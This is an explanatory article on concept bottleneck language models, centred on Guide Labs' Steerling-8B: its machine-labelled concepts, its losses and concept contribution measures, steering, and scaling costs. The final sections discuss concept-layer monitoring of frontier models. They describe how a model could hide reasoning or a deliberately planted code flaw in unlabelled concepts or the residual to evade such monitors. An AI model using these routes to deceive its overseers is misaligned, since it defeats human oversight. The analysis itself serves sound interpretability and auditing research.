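Developers can build a language model around a list of named concepts, instead of naming the concepts a network has already learned. The first such models classified texts. In 2023 Ludan and colleagues introduced text bottleneck models, in which a large language model does the annotator's work. It reads some examples and proposes a concept, such as "quality of the food" for restaurant reviews. It then scores every text for that concept, and a linear label predictor learns from the scores. The language model proposes further concepts after seeing texts that the predictor got wrong. On 12 datasets, these models were about as accurate as some ordinary classifiers but less accurate than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. A user can see how much a low food score reduced the predicted rating, but not why the language model gave that score.

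Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models (CB-LLMs), by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), include the concepts inside the network. For classification, the method resembles the label-free CBM for images, but ChatGPT proposes the concepts and a text-embedding model scores them instead of CLIP. Before training, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero in every text outside the concept's class. This removes many errors, but it also builds the label into the concept scores. For example, a complaint about slow service counts as absent from a review that is positive overall. Sun and colleagues report accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuned models, and sometimes above it.

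### A side channel for writing text

Generating text is harder for a bottleneck because a few topics, such as sport or business, aren't enough to determine the next token. For generation, a CB-LLM therefore has an unlabelled layer beside the concept layer and uses both to predict the next token. If the unlabelled layer also encodes the topic, changing the concept layer's value for "sport" has little effect.

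Sun and colleagues address this with adversarial training similar to CausaLM's. They train the unlabelled layer to make a small topic classifier as uncertain as possible, so with four news topics the target is a probability of 25% for each. Information about the topic then has to pass through the concept layer, where a user can change it. They report that this made the topic of the text much easier to control, with little loss of fluency. But the training removes only what this classifier can detect, and each model had only a few concepts.

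Unlabelled channels had already appeared in generative models for other data. In concept bottleneck generative models (2024), Aya Ismail and colleagues used a penalty to keep the unlabelled vectors perpendicular to the concept vectors. In 2025 they extended the approach to protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of text.

### Steerling-8B and its machine-made labels

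Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters, 33,732 labelled concepts and 1.35 trillion training tokens. The company describes it as the first model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to readable concepts and to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. Guide Labs made all the measurements reported here, and no independent test seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

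The claim about training data concerns only similarity. The system looks up training passages whose embeddings resemble the output's, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that these passages influenced the output.

People couldn't annotate a trillion tokens by hand, so the company built a pipeline called Atlas that leaves nearly every judgement to other models:

1. Software cuts 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them about 150 tokens long. The language model Mistral Small gives each chunk short tags for features such as subject, purpose and tone, which produces 14 million different tags.
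2. K-means clustering sorts the tags into 80,000 groups. Mistral Small rates how coherent the groups are, and the pipeline discards about 17,000 of them. The same model names the rest, and merging near-duplicates leaves about 33,600 concepts.
3. A smaller network learns from 2.3 million chunks to predict these concepts, then annotates the 11 billion chunks of the full training corpus. It also assigns about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for categories relevant to AI alignment.

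Mistral Small also rated the results from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). Concepts derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50. The smaller network's predictions for new chunks averaged 2.94, just below "moderately present". On small samples, people rated tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did. Even so, Steerling learned from many labels that describe only a minor aspect of a passage.

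### Do people recognise the concepts?

Madsen and colleagues tested the names in the library on people. For each of 100 concepts $c$, they listed the words $w$ with the highest lift in the chunks labelled with that concept:

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "yeast" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about baking and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200. Nine annotators saw only these lists, named each one and rated its coherence. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and called them incoherent or noisy in 17%.

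Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names taken from other concepts averaged 2.72 if their wording was similar and 2.08 if they came from a nearby subject area. Atlas's names therefore generally describe the word lists well. However, Mistral Small was given 50 to 100 tags for each group, while the participants were given only the word lists, so the study doesn't show that machines name concepts better than people.

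The study also did not involve Steerling. Even if "baking" is a good name for the chunks labelled with it, the model's own value for "baking" may not represent baking. To test this, Madsen and colleagues found the tokens that each concept pushes the model towards most strongly, and Mistral Small rated how well these tokens matched the concept's name. The finished base model averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that a significant number of tokens were off-topic and 4 means that there was only minor noise.

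### Known, unknown and residual parts

Most language models write one token at a time from left to right, but Steerling writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts as 64 blank markers, and the model repeatedly fills in the position where its prediction is most confident. Because the model is trained on text with missing words, replacing a word in the prompt with a blank is a reasonable way to test how much that word mattered.

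The concept layer comes after all the transformer layers and just before the step that computes the token scores. It divides the final activations $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Each labelled concept has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$. The 101,196 unknown concepts work in the same way, with activations $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$, but have no labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, the score of token $y$, with weights $W_y$, divides into the same three parts:

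$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Suppose $h$ is (2.5, 1.5) and the weights for the token "flour" are (2, 1). With one active concept of each kind, the sum might be:

| Part | Vector | Contribution to the score of "flour" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "baking", 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| Unknown concept, 0.5 × (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.9 |
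| Total | (2.5, 1.5) | 6.5 |

The sum is exact even if the concepts are wrong. If the model gave "baking" an activation of 0.1, the concept's contribution would fall to 0.4, the residual's would rise to 4.1, and the total would still be 6.5. The concepts are informative only if training makes them represent what their names describe and leaves little for the residual to contribute.

### Four losses

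Steerling's main training objective combines four losses:

- The language-modelling loss measures how well the model predicts the hidden tokens.
- The concept loss compares the known activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model combines its activations $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ at the hidden tokens $t$ into the probability that the concept appears at least once, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$. With activations of 0.5 and 0.4 at two tokens, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
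- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever part of $h$ the correct known concepts don't account for, which shrinks the residual.
- The independence loss penalizes correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that both don't encode the same information.

Training also randomly blanks out some of the residual, 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily. Early in training, the annotated concepts replace the model's predictions, which limits leakage. This replacement becomes less frequent and eventually stops, because no annotations are available when people use the model. Leakage can then return, and none of the four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues track would detect extra information in a named concept. The independence measure detects only linear relationships between the known and unknown parts.

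### How much of the prediction the concepts carry

The company's main measure, concept contribution, is the sum of the absolute sizes of the known and unknown contributions, divided by the sum of all three absolute sizes. In the "flour" example it is 5.6/6.5, or 86%. The table gives the results after each stage of training. The second stage added 150 billion tokens to the original 1.2 trillion, and the third trained the model to follow instructions.

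| | After 1.2 trillion tokens | After 1.35 trillion tokens | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between concept names and tokens (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Dependence between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The 87.6% includes the unknown concepts, so it isn't the share of a prediction that comes from named concepts. In the "flour" example, "baking" alone contributes 55%. Steerling can use at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token, so the unknown ones could easily contribute more than the known ones.

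Measuring contributions by absolute size can also hide cancellation. If the known part adds 5 to a score, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%, although the final score equals the residual's contribution.

As a more direct test of whether the model needs the residual, Guide Labs removed it and reports only a small effect on several benchmarks. But a smaller model trained without a residual scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, compared with 36% for a model trained with one. Guessing gives 25%, so the model without a residual lost nearly half of the improvement over guessing. The company's original design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual, and the next-token predictor received only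 the known and unknown parts. Guide Labs added the residual to Steerling for performance, but it lets information bypass the concepts.

The reported concept loss of 0.002 also looks better than it is, because nearly all of the 33,732 labels are absent from any given chunk. The annotating network predicted about 8.3 labels per chunk in its own test. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8.3/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs also reports a ROC AUC of 0.962 for concept detection, which is much better evidence that the known activations follow the labels, although those labels also came from a machine.

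### Steering towards a concept

To make Steerling write about a concept, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's vector to the activations in several layers before the concept layer. A correction to a CBM instead changes the concept values in the bottleneck itself. A language model then rates Steerling's text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appears and for quality.

After the first stage of training, steering towards 72 random concepts scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers steered. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of steering during training, so they added four short phases that trained the model to respond to the added vectors, using about 400 million tokens with more precise labels.

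After the second stage, the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. Their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low, was 1.148, compared with 1.156 for prompting the earlier version of the model. Steering produced the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the output was of lower quality, so steering had no overall advantage. This comparison doesn't cover suppressing a concept, which prompts may do less reliably.

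### What the concept layer costs

Ismail and colleagues say interpretability imposes a "fixed tax", meaning that the concept layer makes a model slightly worse by an amount that doesn't grow with scale. They trained left-to-right and diffusion models at three sizes and found that the learning curves were nearly identical with and without the layer.

Madsen and colleagues extended the study to models with 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the concept layer. Because the concept list stays the same size, the layer falls from about 89% of all parameters in the smallest model to about 4% in Steerling. They summarized the results with a standard formula for the loss of a model with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

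$$L(P, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L_\infty$ is the lowest loss the model could reach with unlimited parameters and data, and the other constants describe how quickly the loss approaches that level. The formula, fitted to the smaller concept models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72.

This shows that models with a concept layer scale fairly predictably, but it doesn't show how the layer affected Steerling's performance, because there is no ordinary model trained in the same way for comparison. The study's concept experiments each used between $10^{19}$ and $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Steerling used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, about 250 times as many as the largest experiment.

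The fits are also too uncertain to show that the layer worsens performance by a fixed amount. For left-to-right models, the estimated $L_\infty$ was 1.19 with the layer and 1.86 without it. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the layer would improve very large models, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. Madsen and colleagues also suspect that the large concept list held back the smallest models, which would make the improvement with scale look steeper. The evidence is consistent with the layer making performance slightly worse, at least for a concept list of this size. But the company hopes to reach millions of concepts, and a longer list would add parameters.

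Their interpretability measures also improved with compute in the smaller models. Steerling did slightly worse than that trend predicted on two measures. Its concept contribution was 87.6% instead of 91.5%, and its match between names and tokens was 3.77 instead of 3.87. Its known and unknown parts were less dependent on each other than predicted, but this dependence increased late in the first stage and again during instruction tuning.

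The next table compares Steerling with other open models. The two columns use different sets of tests, and the figures for the other models come mostly from published reports.

| Model | Average before instruction tuning (%) | Average after instruction tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
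| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base model scored about 6 points below the average of these five, and its instruction-tuned version about 12 points below. The company stresses that competing base models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling's training also had problems unrelated to the concept layer, including too little mathematics and code and a period in which too many tokens were hidden. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much performance is lost to interpretability, but "competitive" is a generous description of the instruction-tuned model.

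### Could concept layers make frontier systems legible?

If the drawbacks stay small, a developer could build a concept layer into a frontier model and record which concepts contribute to each token. A monitor could then raise an alarm when, say, a concept related to weapons appears in an unexpected place. The known concepts would also keep their names from one training run to the next, whereas most directions in a sparse autoencoder change with the random seed.

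Steerling was trained with far less compute than frontier models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, about 130 times Steerling's compute. Frontier models of late 2026 exceed that threshold. They also go through extensive reinforcement learning and work for long periods as agents, while Steerling's training stopped at supervised instruction tuning. Its results therefore can't show whether concepts keep their meaning under extensive reinforcement learning.

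A more basic limitation is that the exact sum covers only the computation after the transformer. If a model answers 17 × 24 with "408", the sum might attribute the answer to the concept "arithmetic", but the layers that did the multiplication remain as opaque as in any other model. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the entire model is understandable. They can trace a concept back to influential words in the prompt, which may be enough to find out why a model brought up a topic, but doesn't reveal the steps of a calculation or a plan.

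Important reasoning could also go unread in the unknown concepts. People may inspect and name these concepts later, as they do with sparse autoencoders, which is a reasonable way to extend the library. But until someone has checked the names, the unknown part is still a side channel, divided into smaller pieces. Publishing separate shares for known and unknown concepts, and testing the model with the unknown ones removed, would show how much depends on them.

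Even a model that used only known concepts might not reveal its motives. Atlas builds its concepts mainly from the subject and style of short passages, which often don't show a motive. If an AI agent deliberately hid a flaw in a program, every token could be ordinary code, correctly explained by concepts such as "error handling". A concept for texts about deception wouldn't necessarily become active when the model itself deceives someone. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future libraries could grow and adapt, and developers could add staged examples of deceptive behaviour. But they would have to know the true motive in each example, and a model might represent a real motive differently from a staged one. Natural language autoencoders, a post hoc alternative, need no fixed list of concepts, because one model describes the activations in free text and another tries to rebuild them from the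 description.

Training on concept labels might also make a model look readable without being so. The forum post *Steerling-8B* makes this objection, calling the concept loss an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. The post argues that the named concepts may have no causal effect on the model's decisions, but doesn't test this. The argument also needs some qualification. A concept's contribution is part of the token's score, so removing it with the other parts fixed changes the score. The concept loss also rewards the model for matching the labels, including those for undesirable content, and doesn't reward it for hiding anything.

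The objection is stronger for the decision behind the score. A model could learn to activate "error handling" whenever the text resembles error handling, while earlier layers choose the code for another reason. The model would be under more pressure to hide that reason if developers rewarded models for using approved concepts, which Madsen and colleagues propose as a direction for future training. A model could then earn the reward by moving an unwanted motive into the unknown concepts or the residual. Researchers could test for this by training a model with a concept layer to pursue a hidden goal, rewarding it for showing only acceptable concepts, and asking auditors who don't know the goal to find it.
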